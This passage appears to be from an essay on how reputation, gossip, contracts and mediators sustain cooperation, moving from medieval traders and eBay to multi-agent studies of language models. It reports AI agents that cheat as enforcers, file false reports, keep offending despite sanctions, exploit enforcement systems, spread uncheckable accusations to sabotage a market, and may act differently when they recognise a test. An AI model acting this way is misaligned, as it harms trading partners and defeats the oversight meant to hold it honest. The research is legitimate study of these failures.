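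In all 1,024, players in good standing help good partners and refuse bad ones, and onlookers approve of exactly the people who follow that rule. Image scoring fails this test because its players refuse cheats and then condemn others for doing the same. Simple standing also fails it, because its players approve of people who help cheats. This lets unconditional helpers do as well as everyone else, and once they are common, cheats can exploit them. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations went through this cycle repeatedly.

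When errors are very rare, only 256 combinations are stable in all three kinds of game, and these also require contrition. A player in bad standing cooperates with the next partner, whoever it is, and so regains good standing. A farmer who mixed up the day can quickly make amends this way.

These results depend on everyone agreeing about each person's reputation. Peña and colleagues assume that one observer judges each interaction and everyone accepts the judgment. If people form their own opinions, an onlooker who wrongly thinks Bob is honest will condemn Ann for refusing him, and others may then condemn the onlooker for refusing Ann. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) notes that rules using more information may also be more vulnerable to noise and errors. People need a way to bring their opinions closer together, and they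 usually do this by talking about each other.

### Gossip among artificial agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied gossip in a helping game where no two agents meet twice. They proved that if only the two agents involved see what happened, selfish agents never help. If the recipient can broadcast a message about the other agent, cooperation becomes possible when γ is at least c/b and the game has no known end. But universal refusal is still an equilibrium, because if everyone ignores the messages, nobody has a reason to earn a good one.

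They then let agents built on language models comment publicly on one another in five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Cooperation rose. The agents gradually shut out persistent defectors and coped with false gossip by comparing it with their own experience. Simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the written comments, perhaps because a comment can explain whom an agent refused and why, which is the information a standing rule requires.

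In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) used agents that start with no strategy and learn from rewards. Fifteen of them played a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of five that were reshuffled every round. The agents learned to defect when there were no reputations, but with reputations they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether their opinions reached the whole population or only nearby agents. Gossip may have added little, because each agent saw four others play in every round and could soon judge most of the population for itself.

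How widely reputation spread mattered more in a second game, in which ten agents picked apples that grew back only if some were left. Reputation more than doubled the average harvest, and agents picked more sustainably when opinions spread more widely. But when every agent heard every opinion, the harvest was also divided less equally. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation then became a target for the whole population and had trouble recovering.

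The design explains part of this success. Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, on a scale from −1 to 1, directly to its reward. Among cooperators, an agent that always cooperated could receive 3 (2 plus 1 for reputation), while one that always defected received 2 (3 minus 1). Cooperation therefore brought the higher reward even if nobody punished defectors. The agents also reported their opinions truthfully, whereas a selfish agent might slander a rival. The experiment is good evidence that learning agents will work for a good reputation if they value one, but weaker evidence that gossip alone would make them value it.

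### Medieval traders

The economic historian Avner Greif found a human example in the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could sell them and lie about the price. In papers published in 1989 and 1993, Greif used surviving letters to argue that the traders formed a coalition. Members hired one another as agents, paid well enough that an agent would want future work, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a fellow member. A member who cheated a known cheat kept his good reputation, as he would under a standing rule.

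Greif argued that it was in a merchant's own interest to refuse a capable agent who had cheated only somebody else, because such an agent had become a worse risk. An agent in good standing can expect work from the whole coalition, so his w might be 0.9. A known cheat can expect work only from the one merchant who still hires him, so his w might be 0.3. With the farmers' payoffs, anyone whose w is below 0.4 does better by cheating, so the merchant would have to pay the known cheat more than other agents to keep him honest.

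*Whom Can We Trust?*, a collection of research on trust, adds that the arrangement depended on a shared written language and on the likelihood that a cheat would lose friends and status as well as income.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed Greif's account in 2012. They argued that the letters don't show a coalition of this kind, and that the merchants used courts and legal contracts as others did. Greif replied that the law had only a marginal role in keeping overseas agents honest. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, fear of the courts explains some of the honesty that Greif attributes to reputation. The case would then show that merchants cared about their reputations, but not that reputation alone kept agents honest.

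Gossip works less well in a market too big for everyone to know everyone. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled such a market, with the medieval Champagne fairs in mind. In their model, a judge keeps records but has no power to seize anything. Before trading, a merchant can pay a small fee to ask whether a partner has any unpaid judgments. If the partner then cheats, a merchant who asked beforehand can complain, and the judge awards damages. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge reports the unpaid judgment to anyone who later asks about him.

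In the farmers' game, suppose the judge awards 5 units and complaining costs 1. A neighbour who cheats ends up with 9 instead of 10. His victim ends up with 4, the payoff from refusing to deal minus the fee for asking. The neighbour pays the 5 units because he would lose 6 in every later year if he left the judgment unpaid. Asking, complaining and paying are each worthwhile for the person who has to do them, which avoids the free riding that weakens ordinary gossip.

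The history behind this model is disputed too. Edwards and Ogilvie argued, also in 2012, that the rulers of Champagne ran public courts at the fairs and enforced the courts' judgments. If they are right, the fairs did not depend on a judge who had no power to enforce rulings. The model's logic doesn't depend on this history, though, and online marketplaces now keep similar records for millions of strangers.

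### What a good name is worth online

Sellers with better ratings may also write better descriptions or stock better goods, so comparing their prices doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. The dealer, co-author John Swanson, sold postcards and had a net rating above 2,000. He prepared matched pairs of lots, and a random device decided which lot in each pair he would sell under his own name and which under one of seven new names.

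Across 198 pairs, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established name about 8% more. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to nearly 20%.

An 8% premium is a modest reward for a long record of honesty. A seller who sends nothing might gain up to the full price of the item. If his only penalty were having to start again at an 8% discount, it would take about a dozen discounted sales to cancel that gain. Buyers in the experiment therefore came close to trusting strangers by default, presumably because they expected most sellers to be honest or expected eBay and the law to deal with the rest.

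Buyers also seemed to ignore complaints. Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new names one or two complaints each and ran another 35 pairs, but found no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. A sample that small could miss a moderate effect. Still, buyers had good reason to care about complaints. In earlier eBay data on sellers with short records, 0.7% of sales went badly when the seller had no previous complaint or neutral rating, compared with 2.5% when the seller had exactly one.

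The way eBay displayed ratings may explain part of this. At the time, it put only a net score beside each listing, so buyers had to click to find complaints. Resnick and colleagues cite a study in which the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. In the formula above, q is the chance that a partner *knows* about the cheating, so a complaint that nobody reads doesn't raise q.

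### Newcomers and cheap names

Swanson was just as honest under his new names, but buyers couldn't tell whether a seller with no record was a beginner or a cheat starting again. Newcomers are the hard case for default trust because anyone who deals with people until evidence turns up against them will deal with every newcomer, including a cheat who escapes the evidence by changing names after each fraud. Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, call this tactic whitewashing.

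*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how people who change names to escape a bad reputation harm everyone else. Players meet at random in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and after each round some leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but a new name is free. If names were permanent, players could cooperate almost all the time by punishing anyone who had just broken the rules. With free names, a cheat can avoid the punishment by coming back as a newcomer.

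Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes defect in return. This makes being new unpleasant enough that nobody wants to become a newcomer again. Dues also lower the total payoff. With Friedman and Resnick's payoffs, two cooperating players get 1 each, but when an established player defects against a cooperating newcomer, he gets 2 and the newcomer loses 1, for a total of 1 instead of 2. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95.

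Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one in which established players take something from newcomers. Established players have to be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again as newcomers themselves, and taking something from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that gap. In principle, a community could welcome newcomers except after a round in which somebody cheated. But in a large population somebody defects in almost every round, by accident or out of malice, so newcomers would hardly ever be welcomed.

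This limits Nowak and Sigmund's finding that presuming strangers good is advantageous, which holds when people can't change their names. When they can change names freely, full default trust towards newcomers lets cheats return under new names, and honest newcomers have to accept some disadvantage because of them.

The farmers' payoffs show how large the cost must be. Suppose every new identity costs F. A neighbour who cheats gains T − R now. With probability w he will want to deal again, and he then has to pay F for another name. Cheating and re-entering doesn't pay if

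F ≥ (T − R)/w

An honest newcomer pays F once and gains 6 units, compared with not dealing, in every year that he stays:

| Chance of another deal (w) | Lowest F that deters re-entry | Honest newcomer's expected gain before paying F | Share of the gain that F takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 30 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 60 | 7% |

People who expect to stay can easily afford the cost, F. It is hardest on honest people who are only passing through, and below w = 0.4 it would exceed everything they could gain. F must also be higher when cheating is more tempting. If cheating paid 34 instead of 14, F would have to be about 27 at w = 0.9.

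There are many ways to give newcomers worse terms. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and traders in game cards who expected the person without a reputation to send his cards first. An entry fee wastes less because the money goes to somebody else, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can keep out honest poor people. Starting with small deals avoids large losses but creates less surplus in the meantime, and in Friedman and Resnick's model it is less efficient than dues that go to established players.

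Friedman and Resnick preferred to use "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers to remove the problem. An intermediary gives each person a single name for a particular market and never issues that person another one there. Cryptography can keep even the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to sealing a letter containing the chosen name in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. Buyers can then see that the name is genuine and that its owner can't get a second one for that market.

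A trustor who meets someone with such a name can reasonably deal with him by default. He may still cheat her, but he can't erase the record afterwards. The system needs someone who verifies that each applicant is a different person and who can be trusted not to issue extra names to friends.

### False reports, spare names and a last fraud

Permanent names don't help if the records attached to them are wrong. Resnick and colleagues planted complaints for their eBay experiment by using invented buyers to buy items from their own sellers. A dishonest seller could plant praise in the same way. eBay accepted ratings only from people who had completed a sale, so each fake rating cost at least the site's charges. This gives some protection if the charges are higher than the value of the rating.

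Suppressing bad reports can be just as effective. If 80% of partners would normally hear about a cheat and he keeps the news from half of them, q falls from 0.8 to 0.4. At w = 0.9, that is below the 0.44 needed to deter him. Honest people sometimes help him by not reporting what he did. On eBay, about half of buyers left feedback, and sellers received negative ratings only 1% of the time. According to Friedman and Resnick, eBay's founder had to urge users to post deserved complaints, apparently because they feared receiving complaints in return.

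A cheat can also trade under many names at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Swanson used eight, and no bidder gave any sign of noticing. Someone with eight names can cheat under one and keep trading under the other seven. If he paid dues of F for each name, he has only paid them in advance, and the spare names give him no advantage. They become useful when he can recover the dues, for example by having his new names trade with his old ones and praise each other.

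Entry costs do little to stop someone who exploits a good reputation with many people at once. A farmer with a good reputation and w of 0.9 would lose 54 units over the following years if everyone refused him. He has only one day's work to give, but he could promise it to seven neighbours. If he has enough corn for all of them to harvest, he collects 70 units of help, keeps his own day and finishes the year 64 units ahead of an honest farmer. With six neighbours, he would only break even over the long run. This build-then-exploit strategy works against the whole village because all seven deals take place before the first complaint. The village could stop it by limiting how many outstanding promises a farmer can have, however good his record is.

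Someone who plans to leave has a similar temptation, since he will no longer need his name. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which people can sell their names when they leave, so they have a reason to protect their reputations until then. The drawback is that a buyer with worse intentions gets a good record he didn't earn.

### Traders that can be copied

Each of these attacks is easier for software. A program can take a new name instantly, so F is close to zero unless an outsider raises it. An owner can run a thousand copies under a thousand names and have them review one another. Copies can also accept thousands of orders before the first complaint arrives, which makes a final fraud more profitable.

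Updates can make a program's reputation misleading, a problem people mostly don't have. A program that has dealt honestly for a year may receive new instructions or a new underlying model overnight. It keeps its name and record, but the record describes the program as it was before the change, much as a trader's record no longer describes the person using the name once the trader has sold it. The owner may decide to commit fraud only after the program has built its record honestly.

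One advantage of copying for trustors is that one copy's record is evidence about any other copy that runs the same model with the same instructions, so a new copy doesn't have to start as a complete stranger. The evidence is much weaker if the copies have different owners, since either owner may have told its copy to cheat. A record is therefore most useful when it covers both the software version and the person or company that controls it. The prospect of losing future business also deters the owner more reliably than the program, which may not be designed to take that loss into account.

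The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* observes that most mechanisms that protect cooperation between people are not yet in place for AI agents. It recommends that researchers measure, among other properties, whether an agent assumes that its reputation will matter.

Several proposals from 2025 would supply parts of an identity system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, suggests tying an agent to a legally responsible person or company and certifying claims about how it behaves. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South and colleagues, would give an agent signed credentials that state whom it acts for and what it may do. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, sets up public registries of agents and of feedback about them. They would help with some attacks much more than others:

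| Attack | What an identity scheme could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Returning under a new name | Link every name to one verified owner | Owners can set up new companies |
| Many names under one owner | Show that the names belong together | Friends and hired accounts |
| Changing the software behind a good name | Give each version its own certificate | Private instructions that no test covered |
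| False reviews | Accept reviews only from identified trading partners | Partners who collude |
| One last large fraud | Identify who should pay | The money may be gone |

The link to an owner matters most, because it makes a new name as hard to get as a new legal identity. A registry without that link mainly makes records easier to find. ERC-8004 acknowledges that fake agents can inflate one another's reputations. Its identities are also transferable, so an owner can sell an agent's reputation along with the agent.

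Tying every agent to a named owner also reduces privacy, for instance for someone who sends an agent to ask about a disease. Friedman and Resnick's sealed envelope could help here too. An intermediary could confirm that each agent has a real owner, and that the owner has only one name in that market, without revealing who the owner is. Cheated partners could then ruin the name's reputation, but they could sue its owner only if the intermediary kept a way to identify that person.

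## Contracts and mediators, and how AI agents respond to each arrangement

Retaliation and a bad reputation do little to deter a neighbour who is about to leave the village. The trustor may still be able to cooperate with him if they change the arrangement by adding a contract or a mediator. A contract makes payments depend on what each of them does. A mediator acts for everyone who delegates a decision to it, under rules they all know in advance. In principle, either can work between strangers who will never meet again.

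### Payments for keeping or breaking faith

The trustee in the farmers' game gains 4 units by abusing trust, so any penalty above 4 makes honouring it the better choice. Suppose a contract makes him pay the trustor 5 units if he doesn't return her help:

| With a penalty of 5 | Trustor gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor refuses to deal | 4 | 4 |
| Trustee honours trust | 10 | 10 |
| Trustee abuses trust | 5 | 9 |

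He now loses 1 unit by cheating. If he cheats anyway, she still gets 5, more than she would get by refusing, so she can deal with him whatever she thinks of his character. The village's fine in the earlier example would deter him equally well but leave her with nothing if he cheated anyway.

These figures assume that she always collects. If a court upholds only half of all justified complaints, the penalty must exceed 8 units. If it upholds a quarter, the penalty must exceed 16, which a poor farmer may be unable to pay.

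She could instead offer him a bonus for helping. It must be more than 4 to persuade him and less than 6 to leave her better off than if she refused. A bonus of 5 gives her 5 units and him 15, so he gets 11 of the 12 units of surplus. He also has to rely on her to pay it.

When both players could cheat, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can agree that anyone who cooperates collects 5 units from the other:

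| Prisoner's Dilemma with a contract | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 5, 9 |
| **Defect** | 9, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and the payments cancel out if both cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues use this kind of contract to prove that contracts can sustain cooperation between selfish players.

### Acting through a mediator

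A mediator can achieve the same result without any payments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its rule could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. One player's payoffs are then:

| Player's choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| **Cooperate directly** | 0 | 10 | 0 |
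| **Defect directly** | 4 | 14 | 4 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is 6 units better when the other player also delegates. In the trust game, the mediator could refuse on the trustor's behalf unless the trustee also delegated, so the trustee would get 10 by delegating and 4 otherwise.

The mediator has to control the actions it promises. It can't stack a farmer's sheaves, but it can easily carry out a trade between two programs. The parties also have to choose a good rule and use it. It is still an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the mediator and defect, or for everyone to reject the contract.

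### Programs that read each other's code

Software could make this kind of conditional bargain without a third party. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a "program equilibrium", in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate, and each player earns 10. A player who submits anything else will face a defector and get at most 4, so neither player gains by switching.

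Comparing texts is fragile, because one extra space makes two otherwise identical programs count as different. A later design by Caspar Oesterheld relies on behaviour instead. The program cooperates with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 20 programs on average. The last program always cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy it. Against this design, a program that always defects averages only 4.5 units.

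Both versions require proof that the code shown is the code that will run. This is especially hard to prove for language models, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules, and on instructions that an owner may keep private. Tewolde and colleagues suggest testing this arrangement in future work.

Telling agents how similar they are is a looser substitute for contracts and mediators. Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that language models generally cooperated more when they saw higher similarity scores. But whether the scores were arbitrary or came from meaningful evaluations made little difference, and models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. A cheat who could fake a high score would probably do well.

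### Trusting the enforcer

A trustor who relies on the contract's penalty has assurance, so she no longer has to trust her neighbour on what the contract covers. But she does have to trust whoever enforces it.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested what happens when the enforcer cheats. The agents, all running on a Grok model, lived in a simulated town where they could steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings. In one study the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the system that checked every action. While the host was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, but it upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents.

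The other agents did not protect themselves. They kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it.

In ten other runs, every organisation checked a shared, signed record for itself, and the same attempts to cheat produced no crimes and no false convictions. This is encouraging, but Hyland-Wood and his co-authors helped design the system they were testing, and the agents had no means of attacking it. Such a record also moves some of the trust to whoever writes the rules and the software.

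The town also shows that penalties can fail to deter. In another of the studies, one agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. A penalty above 4 deters only an agent that adjusts its behaviour to penalties. Blocking the harmful action beforehand, as the town's rules did in some runs, doesn't require the agent to respond to penalties.

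Agents may also turn enforcement against their rivals. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement systems for competitive advantage without being trained or told to. Systems designed to resist such exploitation did so in three simulated environments.

### Wording, and what a contract leaves out

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write their own contracts. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of red and blue squares, and each move used up a chip of the square's colour. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so on some boards neither could finish without the other's help. They could promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but nothing forced them to keep those promises.

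Some pairs could also negotiate a binding contract first. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether it covered a move. On boards where each player needed the other, the share of games in which both finished was:

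- 61% with no contract
- 79% with a contract in code
- 46% with a contract in ordinary language

The judge was highly accurate, so misreadings don't seem to explain the poor result for ordinary-language contracts. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares on average, but the players needed help with four, so they usually had to make further deals. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many deals as players with contracts in code. When they turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with contracts in code. They seem to have assumed that a loosely worded agreement covered more than it did.

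Even a precise contract can't cover everything. Suppose the farmers have a contract and can prove whether the neighbour came, but not how carefully he stacked the sheaves. Careless stacking saves him 1 unit of effort and reduces the trustor's payoff by 4. A selfish neighbour comes but stacks carelessly, so he finishes with 11 and she finishes with 6. The contract secures 9 of the 12 units of surplus. The other 3 depend on his character, since he will stack carefully if he values a unit for her at least a quarter as much as a unit for himself.

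Some contracts can't distinguish between situations that call for different actions. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives a general proof that if selfish parties would act wrongly in some of those situations, no payment or penalty in the contract recovers the whole loss. It also proves that agents that give enough weight to each other's welfare can recover it. The proof assumes that every available contract leaves some situations of this kind, so it doesn't show how common they are.

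In experiments where language models managed shared resources, agents that cared about the others' welfare did better than selfish ones under every type of contract. Huang and colleagues also warn that selfish agents can exploit the caring ones unless there is some way to verify who is cooperative. So the trustor still has to judge her partner or take a chance on him for whatever the contract doesn't cover.

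### Six models, four dilemmas

CoopEval, the test by Tewolde and colleagues, compared contracts and mediators with repeated dealing and reputation. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played every game three times, and the six models made more than 50,000 decisions.

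The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game in which both players chose at the same time, a public goods game for three players, and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both prices down to 2.

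Tewolde and colleagues added one arrangement at a time:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round, and saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round. They saw either a partner's recent record alone, or also the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- **Mediation and contracts.** Each player proposed a mediator or a contract, all the players voted, and the winning proposal was then available to them.

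On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the averages were:

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
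| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Without any arrangement, the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about a fifth of the time.

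Contracts had the highest overall average mainly because of the public goods game. In the trust game, which is closest to the farmers' situation, repetition did slightly better than contracts or mediation. In Tewolde and colleagues' Stag Hunt, where nobody is tempted to cheat a cooperative partner, players averaged 3.7 points with no arrangement, 4.3 with contracts and 5.0 with the shorter reputation record. Contracts seem to be most useful when the temptation to cheat is strong and to add needless complication otherwise.

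Most models could design a workable deal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, since all the players could vote for it. Mediation did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

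Contracts benefited some players more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56, although its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

The models' written reasoning suggests that enforcement replaced trust. A partner's trustworthiness came up often under repetition and reputation but hardly ever under mediation and contracts, where the models mostly reasoned about what would earn them the most points.

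### Why selection favoured cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated, over 1,000 steps, a population in which models that earned more became more common. With no arrangement, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation or contracts it reached 1.00. They did not run this test for reputation.

With no arrangement, a defector earns more than a cooperator against the same partners, so selection eliminated GPT-4o. The arrangements reverse this. For example, an agent whose partner delegates gets 10 units if it also delegates and 4 if it doesn't. As agents that use the arrangement badly become rarer, the others meet better partners. Qwen initially had the second-highest score in the public goods game with contracts, but the second-lowest after selection, perhaps because it had relied on partners that died out.

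This result is good news for anyone designing a marketplace for selfish agents, but the selection process included only six general-purpose models. None of them was built to exploit the arrangements, and an agent that was might have spread instead.

### Why more reputation detail did not help

The fuller record contains the information that a standing rule needs, so in theory it should have worked better. Tewolde suggests that the extra information was a distraction. The models had to interpret a long history, work out what it predicted and then choose a response, whereas a contract states what each action will cost. Under the reputation arrangement, the models mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of their reasoning.

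The models also had no shared rule for judging a partner's record. When partners changed every round, they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history, so a good record did little for its owner. In the first round, when nobody had a record, the models were only slightly hesitant to cooperate in the trust game. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all except the Gemini models free rode or undercut their partners at least half the time.

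The evidence that more detail does harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. Tewolde and colleagues repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma with different history lengths and continuation probabilities. Average payoffs with the fuller record were slightly higher in two of the five settings and slightly lower in three. Tewolde stresses that CoopEval tested particular versions of each arrangement, and that a reputation system with an agreed rule for judging people might do better.

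### Other games and other instructions

CoopEval's contracts were enforced perfectly, so nobody had to prove a breach, collect a debt or pay a lawyer. Its four games were short enough that a contract could cover almost everything that might happen. Newer models have since replaced the six it tested, which are all at least a year old.

The Cooperative AI Foundation earlier questioned how much such games can show. Small changes in wording can alter a language model's choices, and the classic games are probably in the models' training data. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, or cooperate because they are bad at pursuing the goal they were given. Tewolde and colleagues reduced one of these problems by leaving out the games' names and giving the actions neutral labels.

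Near-universal defection depends on the setting. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical models decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute, with no manager and no communication. Claude cooperated 100% of the time, GPT-4o 99.7% and Gemini 96%, but Grok only 16% and Qwen never. Cooperation required less there than in CoopEval, since Claude gave only half its tokens on average. Even so, the results differ too much from CoopEval's baseline to treat it as typical of AI agents.

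The board game by Wyse and colleagues also used self-interested agents. Without contracts, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to keep 1% of its promises to pay for a partner's move, while Qwen-3-30B failed to keep 94%. Some of these failures may have happened because a player had run out of chips. A trustor who knows which model she is dealing with may therefore need a contract much more with some partners than with others.

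### A market with deceptive traders

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested eight arrangements in a richer setting. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. Producing a unit cost 1, and consuming a unit of a needed good was worth 3. Agents could talk, negotiate trades and take goods without delivering their own. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added 16 programmed cheats. The total gains per honest trader were:

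| Arrangement | Total gain |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Choosing one's trading partners | 1,352 |
| A regulator with escalating fines | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

This result matches CoopEval's on mediation but not on contracts. Agents with contracts made 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only communicate. They rejected many proposals or let them lapse, and parties broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6 units. The programmed cheats probably account for some of those breaches. Honest traders gained little from signing because they would have delivered anyway. Using the mediator took one step and was free, which is rarely true of real mediators.

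The market also did fairly well with communication alone. Its agents met the same partners repeatedly and kept records of how each had behaved, so the communication-only baseline already included much of what CoopEval tested as repetition.

Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the mediated market. The most damaging of their six sets of instructions combined tempting offers with private messages that described a real trade and added an accusation nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. Honest traders' gains fell by 13%, but the market didn't collapse.

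The exact size of the damage is doubtful, because each version was run only once and the crudest saboteurs seemed to raise honest traders' gains by 14%. The results are more informative about how the attack worked. In the first 50 rounds after the saboteurs arrived, honest agents traded with one another 28.5% less than when the cheats were simple programs. The mediator could guarantee a trade once both sides had delegated it, but agents still had to decide whom to approach.
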